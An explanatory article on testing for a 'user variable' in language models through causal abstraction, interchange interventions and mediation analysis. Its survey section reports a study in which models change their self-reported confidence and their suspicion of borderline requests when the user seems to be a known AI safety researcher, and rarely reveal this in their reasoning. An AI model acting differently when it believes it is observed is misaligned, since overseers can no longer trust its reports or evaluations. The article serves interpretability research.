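# Testing for a user variable in a language model with causal abstraction

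## What it would mean for a language model to have a user variable

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to answer people, and they often answer the same request differently depending on who appears to be asking. One proposed explanation is a *user variable*, a quantity inside the network that represents an estimate of what the user is, for example a child or an adult, and on which the reply depends. This estimate is a state of the network and implies no awareness. One way to test for such a variable is causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a small diagram of causes and effects describes what a large network computes.

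Suppose an adult types "How are babies made?" into a chatbot, and an eight-year-old types the same question after a remark about school. A full medical account may suit the adult, but the child needs something short and concrete, perhaps with a suggestion to ask a parent. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, use this question to motivate KIDBench, a benchmark of 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might plausibly ask. They put each question to 13 models, first with no sign of a child, then with added wording that implied a child, and finally with an instruction stating that the user was a child aged 7–11. Another model graded from 1 to 5 how well each answer suited a child. Implying a child raised the average score by 0.887 points, stating the age raised it by a further 0.780, and all 13 models showed the same ordering. The grader marked 88.0%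 of the answers given without a cue as a poor match for a child's stage of development, so by default the models were in effect answering an adult.

### Two explanations of the same behaviour

The conversation text is everything the model has received so far, including its own earlier replies. Any part of it that is evidence about the user is a cue: a stated age, a name, a turn of slang. The request variable stands for what the user is asking and talking about, apart from who the user is. With these terms, the two explanations look like this:

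```
With a user variable
  conversation text -> user variable    -> output
  conversation text -> request variable -> output

With separate cues
  stated age           -> output
  mention of a teacher -> output
  childish spelling    -> output
  wording of request   -> output
```

A model with a user variable derives that variable, U, and a request variable, R, from the text and computes its output as Y = f(U, R). A model with separate cues computes Y = g(c₁, c₂, ..., cₙ, R), where each cue c has its own effect. U has to be small, because if it could hold a copy of the whole conversation, the first formula would fit every model.

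The two accounts differ on what happens when different cues point to the same kind of user. If "I'm eight" and a childish misspelling both set U to "child", they must have the same effect on the answer to any request. If the cues act separately, the stated age could simplify the vocabulary and prompt the advice to ask a parent, while the misspelling only simplifies the vocabulary. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, drew the contrast for a lecture audience as a path from user input to output through a "user model", with a bypass labelled "simple word associations". A real network may well contain both paths.

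There is some reason to expect a user variable. Researchers at Anthropic point out on the company's Alignment Science Blog that predicting how a web forum discussion continues requires simulating the participants, with their goals, writing styles and personality traits. A network that can do this could also simulate the person typing. But training rewards good predictions however the network makes them, so this argument doesn't show that the network must gather its evidence about a person in one place.

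Both diagrams are structural causal models. Such a model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its direct causes. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and recomputes the variables that depend on it, using their original functions. The notation do(U = child) means that U is set to "child", regardless of the value the text would have given it.

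Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, applied this apparatus to chatbots. Their example is the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American user, for whom the answer is brown, while "colour" would suggest a British user, for whom it is black and white. In their model, the text determines its meaning S and the user's background B, which together determine the response Y. Background has a causal effect if, for some values b₀ and b₁, the distribution of responses under do(B = b₀) differs from the distribution under do(B = b₁). Jin and colleagues judged that locating B inside a language model and setting it directly was beyond the interpretability research of the time, so they instead rewrote the question in another user's style, trying to preserve its meaning, and compared the responses. Such a rewrite changes the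 cues along with any user variable, so both diagrams predict a difference in the responses.

### How models respond to different users

The same limit applies to the rest of the behavioural evidence, though it leaves little doubt that current models adapt to the user they infer. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran Claude through Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the user's e-mail address in the conversation text. They supplied 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the US population. The tasks were unrelated to identity. In one, the model chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way.

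For well-known people in AI, that confidence was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than for ordinary users, but individuals varied widely. When the supplied identity was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread for ordinary users, and Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Zhong and colleagues then compared her identity with ordinary ones on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for her in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The models rarely mentioned any of this. In the main runs on Claude, a second model found explicit references to a recognisable user in only 118 of 14,066 reasoning traces, so reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to determine what it has inferred.

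Some results appear to favour separate cues over a single user variable. When Zhong and colleagues told Claude that an invented user tested models for misalignment, its confidence also fell, but switching off its written reasoning weakened this effect far more than it weakened the effect of a famous name. The two cues therefore seem to affect confidence through at least partly different processes. But they may also indicate different users, since a particular famous researcher and an unknown person in the same line of work need not share a value of U.

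In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found a sharper mismatch in GPT-5. The model declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man/woman" and asked for more context. When its stored notes on the user mentioned sports associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male occupation from a pair in 82.7% of cases, compared with 62.5% when they mentioned sports associated with women. Stated and implied gender therefore led to different behaviour, but a model with a user variable could still behave this way, because asking for advice "as a woman" is a different request, for gender-based advice, which the model could decline.

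A similar difficulty affects the experiment in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026), which told six models that the user was a teen and asked for film and television recommendations. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable answers in 80% of cases, often recommending titles with adult ratings. The researchers then changed a single phrase, such as "a good movie" to "an explicit movie", while still describing the user as a teen. Harm-associated words like this lowered Qwen3.5-27B's rate of unsuitable answers by as much as 57.3 percentage points, largely because it refused more often, but raised Gemini-3-Flash's rate by a similar amount.

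This result counts against the idea that "teen" affects every answer in the same way. It does not rule out a user variable, because the new word is part of the request, and f(U, R) may change when R changes. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the word may alter the request's meaning. Because the user is always "teen", the comparison also cannot show whether an adult would have received the same refusals.

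Evidence from ordinary use points slightly the other way. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected two weeks of people's real conversations with a language model. Models mirrored a user's political beliefs more only if they could accurately infer those beliefs from the conversation. This would be expected if models inferred the beliefs from the text and used them to produce the answer. But conversations with enough cues for an accurate inference also contain more cues that could affect the answer directly.

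### The user as the model takes them to be

A user variable, if a model has one, describes the user as the model takes them to be. If a child writes like an adult, the variable's value would be "adult". In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the models received names and addresses, some of them invented, and none of the people named took part. When the researchers repeated the test on another model, GLM-5.2, the second-largest shift came from "Angel Diaz", an invented person with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

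Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) build their method on this distinction in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They ask a model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation and record the probabilities it assigns to the options, without checking them against the real person. A model that mistakes a child for an adult and consistently answers accordingly has a user variable with the wrong value. For the same reason, guessing users' ages accurately doesn't prove that a model has a user variable.

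If researchers ask a model how old a user is, the model might estimate the user's age only to answer that question, and not use the estimate when the user asks for a film. To find out whether the model uses an age estimate to recommend a film, researchers have to look at the computation that produces the recommendation.

### Reading and changing the network's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B has 24 layers and uses 2,880 numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from the current numbers and adds the result to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and earlier layers pass information to later ones through it. After the last layer, the network turns it into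 a score for every possible next token. Hidden activations are the values inside the network at any stage between the input and those scores.

To claim that a network has a user variable, researchers must specify a site, the part of the activations (a layer, a token position, a direction or a group of directions) that holds the variable's value. They usually start with a linear probe. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 messages in which invented users stated their gender, race and social class, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. They then fitted probes, simple classifiers that predict one of two classes from the sign of w·h + b, where h is the activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The probes were nearly perfect in the three larger models.

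A successful probe shows that a researcher can read the attribute from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The activations are computed from the text, so if the text contains "I'm a woman", the probe can succeed by detecting a trace of those words. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) cites the principle that no internal representation can carry more information about a target than its input does, and proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies and found that the text alone largely explained some of their claims. Even a probe that beats the floor doesn't show that the network uses the attribute. For example, a probe might recover the number of commas in a message even if no later layer used that number.

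Activation steering changes the activations while the network is running. Researchers usually choose a direction v, such as the difference between the average activations for two kinds of user, and replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Viégas and Wattenberg showed a chatbot giving different answers to the same question about travel from Boston to Hawaii. With the user's socioeconomic status at "middle", the chatbot listed airlines with direct flights. With the activations shifted towards "low", it told the user that there were no direct flights. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report further causal evidence of this kind across several chatbots.

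Steering shows that something along the direction v affects the answer. It could be the user's status, or it could be a general association with cheapness that would affect the answer whoever was asking, in which case steering has changed the request variable. Strong steering may also put the network in a state that no real conversation would produce. Interchange interventions, the tool of causal abstraction, instead copy the site's state from a second conversation.

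### What a certificate would have to show

To certify that a network has a user variable, researchers would have to establish four things.

1. The variable affects the output. If they switch the site from "child" to "adult" and leave the text alone, the answer to "How are babies made?" should change accordingly.

2. It carries all the influence of the cues. Suppose the site holds the value "adult" while the text still says "I'm eight". If the answer still comes out in a child's vocabulary, part of the cue's effect is bypassing the variable.

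3. Researchers can change it without changing the request. Holmov and colleagues report that altering the intent a model infers in its user alters whether it refuses a harmful request whose text stays the same. Identical text is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because an edit inside the network can also disturb how the network represents what the user asked.

4. The variable is in the network and not in the analyst's tools. Somebody has to translate thousands of numbers at the site into "child" or "adult", and that translation, the alignment map, is often itself the product of training. A sufficiently flexible map could collect scattered traces of the cues and work out the user's age on its own, and the test would then credit the network with a variable that the map had computed.

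## How an interchange intervention tests a causal abstraction

A neural network is a structural causal model. Its variables are the activations, and its weights determine how each activation depends on earlier ones. Researchers with a copy of the network can read and set any of these variables exactly, but a description with thousands of variables for every token explains very little. Researchers therefore propose a high-level model, which is a much smaller causal model that describes the same computation with variables such as the user and the request. Causal abstraction is the relation that must hold between the two models for the smaller one to be correct.

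### The definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the relation with two maps. The map τ translates a state of the network into a state of the high-level model, and the map ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model. If L is the network, H is the high-level model and i is an intervention, the condition is:

```
τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)
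```

Researchers can either intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention first and apply it to the high-level model. Both routes must give the same result for every intervention that ω covers. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) brings several competing definitions into one framework and calls this consistency requirement the fundamental rule of abstraction.

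Causal abstraction comes from work on causal models in general. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) set out when two causal models with different amounts of detail are consistent. Their motivating example, as Zhang (2024) recounts in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, was a model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease. Experiments seemed to show that raising total cholesterol both increased and reduced the risk. The total combines HDL and LDL, which have different effects, so setting it to a given level has no single effect. A user variable would fail in the same way if its value "child" covered two internal states that led to different answers.

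Beckers and Halpern (2019) added a stricter notion, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level variables. In a network, that group is the site that the alignment map connects to the variable. Some of the network's activations may not correspond to anything in the high-level model.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned this into an experimental method. They studied two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One was based on BERT, an early language model, and answered 88% of a difficult test set correctly, while the other, a simpler network, answered 46% correctly. Unlike the simpler network, the BERT-based one partly matched a high-level model that works out the logical relation between phrases and then combines the results.

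### A high-level model of the user and the request

For the user variable, the high-level model has three equations:

```
U = f(text)
C = h(text)
Y = g(U, C)
```

U is the user variable, C is the request variable, and Y is the answer. C was called R earlier, but R stands for a rotation below. The function f assigns a kind of user to each conversation text, h assigns a request to it, and g gives the answer for each combination of user and request. The text affects Y only through U and C.

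Researchers have to specify all three functions before testing anything. No simple g could predict the exact wording of a chatbot's answer, so Y has to be a broader category, such as "an explanation of mortgages in a child's vocabulary". A person or another model then sorts the actual answers into these categories.

The function f is harder to specify, because U is the user as the model represents them, and researchers usually know only what kind of user they wrote the conversation for. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use the inputs to define the alignment map. The map takes the activation that a conversation produces at the site to the value that f assigns to that conversation. If two conversations with different values of U produce the same activation, the map would have to give that activation two values, so the abstraction fails at that site.

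This could happen because the chatbot mistook a child for an adult. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, keep only inputs on which the unedited network performs its task correctly, so that ordinary errors don't count against the explanation. Here, that would mean leaving out a child's conversation if the chatbot answers it as it would answer an adult. The result then applies only to the conversations that remain.

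### The test as an equality

Let b be the base conversation, s the source conversation and S the site. The test is whether this equality holds:

```
τ_Y( N[S ← S(s)](b) ) = g( f(s), h(b) )
```

On the left, N[S ← S(s)](b) is the network's answer to the base after researchers replace the activation at S with the one the source produces there. The map τ_Y sorts that answer into a category. The right-hand side is the value of g for the user from the source and the request from the base, which researchers can look up without running the network. The base's own cues don't appear on the right, so the equality can hold only if they have no further effect on the answer, which is the screening-off condition.

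Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain the logic with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it first computes x + y and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), with a sum of 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If a site holds x + y, then copying its activation from the source into the base should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The activation might also correlate with z, but if the output matches the predicted sum for every pair of inputs, that information doesn't affect the output through the site. In the chatbot, U corresponds to x + y and C to z.

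### One interchange, step by step

For example, the source could be a short conversation in which a child writes, "We made a volcano at school today! Why do volcanoes explode?" The base could be one in which an adult writes, "My wife and I are buying our first house. How does a mortgage work?" The proposed site could be part of the residual stream at the last token of the message, halfway through the layers.

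1. The researchers run the network on the volcano conversation and store the activation at the site. They don't need its answer.

2. They run the network on the mortgage conversation as far as the site.

3. They replace the activation there with the stored one. The words of the message stay the same, and so does everything the network has computed elsewhere, including at the tokens "My wife and I".

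4. They let the network continue. The later layers compute their values from this mixture, and the network writes an answer.

5. They work out the prediction from the high-level model: g(child, how mortgages work). This might be a short explanation that a bank lends a family money for a house and the family pays it back a little at a time.

6. They sort the network's answer into a category and compare it with the prediction. The pair counts as a success if the two match.

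The intervention can fail in several ways. If the answer is still an adult's explanation of mortgages, the site may not hold the user variable, or cues elsewhere in the base may influence the answer directly. If the network explains volcanoes, the site also carries the request. If the answer is incoherent, the later layers may not be able to process the mixture.

The researchers then swap the roles of the two conversations. With the volcano conversation as the base, the high-level model predicts an explanation of eruptions for an adult, perhaps one that mentions magma pressure and dissolved gases. This second run checks whether the first could have succeeded only because any disturbance at the site makes the chatbot's answers shorter and simpler. If that were the case, the second run would fail.

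The equality depends on the source only through f(s), so sources with the same value of U must be interchangeable. A child asking about dinosaurs should change the mortgage answer in the same way as the child asking about volcanoes, and so should a source whose only cue is a stated age.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers repeat the procedure for many pairs and report the share of successes. For a set P of base-source pairs, interchange intervention accuracy is:

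```
IIA = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[ τ_Y( N[S ← S(s)](b) ) = g( f(s), h(b) ) ]
                 summed over all pairs (b, s) in P
```

The bracket 1[...] equals 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the base and the source are the same conversation in every pair, the interchange changes nothing, so IIA is the share of ordinary answers that the high-level model predicts correctly.

An IIA of 1 is conclusive only when the pairs cover every possible input. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check completely. The network receives four shapes, each one of three kinds, so there are 81 possible inputs. This gives 6,561 base-source pairs for an interchange on one variable and 531,441 combinations for two variables with separate sources. They built the network by hand to match the high-level model, and their code confirms that it does. Nobody can list every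 conversation a chatbot might have, so its IIA is always an estimate from a sample.

To test the complete high-level model, researchers would also need a site for C, the request. An interchange at that site should give g(f(b), h(s)), which in the example is an adult's explanation of volcanoes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) accordingly treats perfect causal alignment as perfect IIA for all the variables in the high-level model. A study that tests only U can show that one site has the causal role of U, but not where the request is represented.

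The choice of pairs also affects the score. Suppose a study has 100 conversations with children and 100 with adults, and tests all 40,000 ordered pairs. In half of them, the base and source have the same kind of user, so the high-level model predicts no change. If that model also predicts every unedited answer correctly, a site with no effect on the network would have an IIA of 50%. Only the informative pairs, for which the high-level model predicts that the interchange changes the output, can distinguish a user variable from such a site. Researchers should report the results for these pairs separately. Even then, as Li and colleagues point out, a single average doesn't show which inputs the explanation fails on.

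### Searching for the site

The method starts from a high-level model and then looks for it in the network, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls "what-then-where". The simplest search tries every combination of layer and token position. GPT-OSS 20B has 24 layers, so a 30-token message has 720 combinations, and researchers would have to test each one on many pairs.

Replacing the entire activation at one of these places is usually too crude. After the last layer, the network computes the next word from the activations at the last token, so replacing all of them there would make the chatbot start its answer about volcanoes. At the first layer, that token's activations contain little information beyond which token it is. In the layers between, a single token's activations may carry information about both the user and the request.

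Nor do the individual numbers in the residual stream have to correspond to individual variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two internal values:

```
h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°
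output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 > 0
```

Suppose researchers propose h₁ as the site for the first input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the interchange should give "true", since it changes the first input to 1. But combining h₁ from the source (0.60) with h₂ from the base (0.94) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network outputs "false". The interchange fails because each internal value mixes the two inputs. If the researchers rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20°, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Replacing the first of these with its source value and rotating again gives the same internal values as the input (1, 1), and the output is "true". The network therefore represents the first input in a combination of the two neurons rather than in either one alone.

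Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns such a rotation. A rotation matrix R re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, and the first k of these form the subspace that should hold the variable. If h_b and h_s are the activations from the base and the source, the edited activation is:

```
h_new = h_b + Rᵀ D R (h_s − h_b)
```

D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and Rᵀ reverses the rotation. The edit sets the base's activation to the source's value inside the subspace and leaves every other direction unchanged. In the example, the subspace should contain the information about childhood but not the information about mortgages.

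Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One high-level model of this task works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. With an eight-dimensional subspace of the first layer, the IIA for this model was 100%, while the best result from a search over groups of neurons was 60%. They also tested a high-level model that stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons until the end. It gives the same answers on every input, but its IIA in the first layer stayed at around 50%, which is chance. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, and may be able to distinguish a user variable from separate cues in the same way.

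### Training the rotation and testing it on new conversations

DAS trains only the rotation R, keeping the network's weights and the high-level model fixed. Each training example contains a base, a source and the output that the high-level model predicts for the interchange. Training adjusts R so that the network gives that output a higher probability. A chatbot's answer of several paragraphs doesn't provide a probability for each category, so researchers need a substitute, such as the probability of a prepared explanation written for a child.

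Training doesn't choose the layer, the token position or the number of dimensions k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training a separate rotation for each of several values of k and keeping the best. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu and colleagues replaced this search with Boundless DAS, which learns a mask of values between 0 and 1 that set how much each rotated coordinate contributes. The choice of token position can still seriously restrict the search. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to BERT, the size of the rotation matrix limited them to the one token the network uses for its final classification. If a chatbot's estimate of the user were spread over several tokens, a search at one token could miss part of it.

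The rotation is trained, so a high IIA on the training pairs is weak evidence. In GPT-OSS 20B, specifying a 64-dimensional subspace of a token's 2,880 numbers takes about 180,000 adjustable numbers, so training may find a subspace that works only for the training conversations. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* therefore evaluates the rotation on interventions held out from training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues instead reported the best IIA of three runs on the training data, so their perfect scores show that a suitable rotation exists for those examples but not how well it generalises.

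To test for a user variable, researchers need to hold out whole conversations. If they divide the 40,000 pairs from 200 conversations at random, practically every conversation will appear in both the training and the test data. Preferably, they should also hold out whole topics and types of cue, since a rotation trained on conversations where children state their age should also work on conversations where children mention a teacher. If researchers use IIA to choose the layer and the subspace, they need a further set of conversations for the final score.

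Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed their task at chance. In small networks, training the rotation could not raise IIA. But when the internal representation was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, IIA increased, because there was more random structure to search through. They took the experiment as a check that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The results support that conclusion for small networks, but less so for large ones, and a map more flexible than a rotation would have even more freedom to exploit random structure.

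A high IIA also doesn't establish what the subspace contains. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested whether BERT represents the fact that one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100%. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and almost completely separated it into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace therefore held the two words separately, and the network had not yet reduced them to the single fact that one implies the other. A supposed user variable could likewise be separate records, one of the stated age and another of the spelling. When the researchers tried the same separation on the network that compares objects, IIA stayed at chance, so that network had reduced the first pair of objects to whether they were equal.

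### Interchange, steering and ablation

Steering and ablation also edit activations, but they test less specific claims. Ablation removes or scrambles information at a site to see whether the network's behaviour gets worse.

| Method | What researchers put at the site | What they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | The activation from a run on the source conversation | The category of answer for every pair |
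| Steering | The base's activation plus a chosen multiple of a chosen direction | Usually only which way the answers will shift |
| Ablation | Zeros, an average, noise or an activation from another input | The loss of some ability |

When Viégas and Wattenberg steered a chatbot towards low socioeconomic status, direct flights to Hawaii disappeared from its answer, but their method didn't specify that this would happen. If the chatbot had recommended cheaper hotels instead, the result would have looked equally good. In an interchange, researchers might take the activation from a conversation in which a low-status user asks about bicycles. They would then have to predict the answer that such a user would get about flights to Hawaii, and any other answer would count as a failure.

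The two methods also differ in what sets the size of the change. In steering, researchers choose the strength α, often by trying several values. In an interchange on a single direction, the source input determines the size. If a child's conversation produces only a small change along that direction, the edit is also small, but it must still change the answer for the test to succeed.

Steering can succeed even where there is no variable. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues consider activations that have the same value for every input. An interchange replaces that value with an identical one, so it can't affect the output, but steering may push the activations to values that no input produces and change the answer. Researchers could then control the chatbot through these activations, even though it doesn't use them to distinguish between users. Geiger and colleagues note that the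 formal definition can include steering if ω assigns a high-level meaning to each steering intervention. In their view, an analysis that doesn't cover interchanges won't uncover how a network reasons, though it may still show how to control that reasoning.

Ablation has a different limitation. If removing the information at a site makes the chatbot answer everyone in the same way, the site probably matters for adapting to users. But the high-level model behind an ablation only has a variable for whether the information is present, not one with the values "child" and "adult". The experiment therefore can't show that setting the site to "child" would make the chatbot explain mortgages as it would to a child.

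An interchange uses values the network itself produced, but this advantage is less complete with DAS. The values inside the subspace come from one real run and the values outside it from another, and no conversation may ever produce the two together. For example, a subspace holding "child" from the volcano conversation could be combined with activations from a message about buying a house with one's wife, a combination the network may never have encountered. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem.

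## Screening off: whether the user variable carries all the influence of user cues

If a user variable carries all the influence of the cues, then its value and the request are enough to predict the category of the answer. Learning that the user stated an age or misspelled a word wouldn't improve the prediction. Philosophers of causation call this relation screening off. The term comes from Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* appeared in 1956, after his death. An event M screens A off from E if A makes no difference to the probability of E once M has happened:

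```
P(E | A and M) = P(E | M)
```

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes two causal structures that typically produce this equality. In a chain, A affects E only through M. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection, so people who caught HIV through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than people who caught HIV another way. With a common cause, M produces both A and E. A drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and brings a storm, so a forecaster who knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

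The claim about chatbots has the form of the chain. The cues take the place of A, the user variable U takes the place of M, and the answer Y takes the place of E. The request variable C appears on both sides because it affects the answer as well:

```
P(Y | cues, U, C) = P(Y | U, C)
```

Chatbots usually choose their words at random, according to probabilities they compute, so each conversation has a distribution of possible answers. If U is "child" and the request is about mortgages, that distribution should be the same whether the conversation contains "I'm eight" or a remark about a teacher.

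### Why ordinary conversations can't settle the question

The network computes U from the text, so the text already determines U. For every network, then:

```
P(Y | text, U) = P(Y | text)
```

The text always screens the user variable off from the answer. This is not evidence about how the network works, because the same is true of anything computed from the text, even an age estimate that the network never uses. Such an estimate would correlate with childish answers only because the text causes both, just as a barometer reading correlates with storms only because air pressure affects both.

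Only the reverse claim, that U and C screen the text off from the answer, is informative. To check it without intervening, researchers need conversations that contain different cues but have the same values of U and C. They can easily vary the cues, but they can't tell the value of U by reading the text. Some combinations of cues and U values also never occur. If the network always sets U to "child" when the text contains "I'm eight", then no ordinary conversation combines that sentence with U = adult, and the probability of an answer given both is undefined. An intervention can create the combination by setting U to "adult" and leaving the sentence in place.

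The reverse claim is also trivial unless U groups different cues together, because a variable that copied the whole conversation would satisfy it.

### Direct and indirect effects

Interventions can separate the effect a cue has through the user variable from the effect it has by other routes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines these two kinds of effect in a way that applies even when they don't sum to the total effect. In one example, about discrimination in hiring, an applicant's sex may influence their qualifications, which in turn influence the decision, but courts ask whether sex affects the decision directly, with everything else the same. For a chatbot, the corresponding question is whether a cue affects the answer when the user variable stays the same.

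Let x* and x be two texts that contain the same request and different cues. U(x) is the value that the network gives U on text x, and Y(x, u) is the answer when the network runs on x with U set to u. Suppose the answer scores 1 if it uses a child's vocabulary and 0 otherwise. Pearl's effects are then:

```
total effect             = Y(x, U(x))  − Y(x*, U(x*))
indirect effect          = Y(x*, U(x)) − Y(x*, U(x*))
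natural direct effect    = Y(x, U(x*)) − Y(x*, U(x*))
controlled direct effect = Y(x, u)     − Y(x*, u)
```

Measuring the indirect effect means keeping the text x* and setting U to the value it would have had on x. An interchange intervention does this, with x* as the base and x as the source. Measuring the natural direct effect means changing the text and keeping U at its old value. These effects are hard to measure in people because, as Pearl explains, researchers would have to test the same person both with and without the treatment, whereas a network can run on the same text any number of times.

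Complete mediation means that the controlled direct effect is zero for every value u and every pair of texts with the same request. A natural direct effect of zero isn't enough. In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it has no effect when aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero. But the drug does work when aspirin is fixed at some other level, so its controlled direct effect at that level isn't zero.

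A chatbot could behave in the same way. Suppose it advises children to ask a parent, or their teacher if the text mentions one, and gives adults no such advice. Researchers who add a remark about a teacher while holding U at "adult" will see no change. If they hold U at "child", the remark changes the advice, so some of its influence doesn't pass through U.

Nor is it enough for the indirect effect to equal the total effect. Consider a chatbot that uses a child's vocabulary if either U is "child" or the text contains a child's stated age:

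| Text | Score with U = adult | Score with U = child |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's message | 0 | 1 |
| The same request with "I'm eight" | 1 | 1 |

When the adult's message is changed to the child's, the total, indirect and natural direct effects are all 1. The natural direct effect is 1 because the stated age produces a childish answer even when U remains "adult". So the user variable doesn't carry all of the cue's influence, even though the indirect effect equals the total effect. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change, from the child's text to the adult's with U held at "child", has a natural direct effect of 0, so the total effect is 1 − 0 = 1.

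Researchers who only copied activations from children's conversations into adults' would therefore miss the bypass. Copying from an adult's conversation into a child's reveals it, because the answer still suits a child and the test fails.

### Two requirements on the interchange

Geiger and colleagues treat causal mediation as a case of causal abstraction in which the high-level model is a chain of three variables. The model with a user variable adds a request to that chain. Under the interchange equality, the answer should be g(f(s), h(b)), where f(s) is the user from source s and h(b) is the request from base b.

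The source requirement is that the source can affect the result only through U, so replacing one source with another that has the same user value must not change the result. A site violates this requirement if it also carries information about the source's topic or about which cue revealed the user's age.

The base requirement applies to any two bases b₁ and b₂ with h(b₁) = h(b₂). For any source, the prediction is the same for both, so the result may depend on the base only through C. Suppose a self-declared adult and a self-declared child ask the same mortgage question. If the model's answers differ after the same interchange, the base's own cues have influenced the answer by another route.

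The converse also holds. If both requirements are met, all pairs whose sources share a user value and whose bases share a request produce the same category of answer, and researchers can define g as that category. This g also predicts the unedited answers, because an unedited answer is the case where one conversation serves as both base and source. Researchers can therefore test the requirements by comparing edited answers with one another, without specifying g in advance. They also have to check that g varies with U, since a chatbot whose answers don't depend on the user meets both requirements.

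Researchers need several kinds of cue for each user value, in both the base and source conversations. If every child in the test set writes "I'm eight" and every adult writes "I'm forty", all sources with U = child share a cue, so a site that holds only the stated age can pass. Such pairs also test the base requirement only against stated ages.

### A network with two registers

A small invented network illustrates the problem. Of its two registers, R1 stores the user's stated age and R2 stores the age that slang implies, each as "child" or "adult". Every conversation contains exactly one kind of cue, so one register holds a value and the other is empty. The two kinds of cue are equally common, and so are the two ages. The network chooses its vocabulary using R1 if R1 holds a value, or R2 if only R2 does. If both are empty, it treats the user as an adult.

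Now suppose researchers propose R1 as the site of the user variable. If all their conversations state an age, the interchange always works and IIA is 100%. If they include slang, the result depends on the kinds of cue in the base and the source:

| Cue in base | Cue in source | After the interchange of R1 | IIA, all pairs | IIA, informative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | Stated age | R1 holds the source's value | 100% | 100% |
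| Slang | Stated age | R1 holds the source's value and overrides R2 | 100% | 100% |
| Stated age | Slang | Both registers are empty, so the answer is for an adult | 50% | 50% |
| Slang | Slang | R1 is still empty, and R2 holds the base's value | 50% | 0% |
| Average | | | 75% | 62.5% |

When both conversations contain slang, the interchange replaces one empty register with another, so the network still answers the base's user. This is correct only if the source's user is the same age, so it is always wrong on informative pairs, where the ages differ. R1 also violates both requirements. When the base's user states that they are an adult, an interchange from a child who states their age and one from a child who uses slang lead to different answers, although U = child in both sources.

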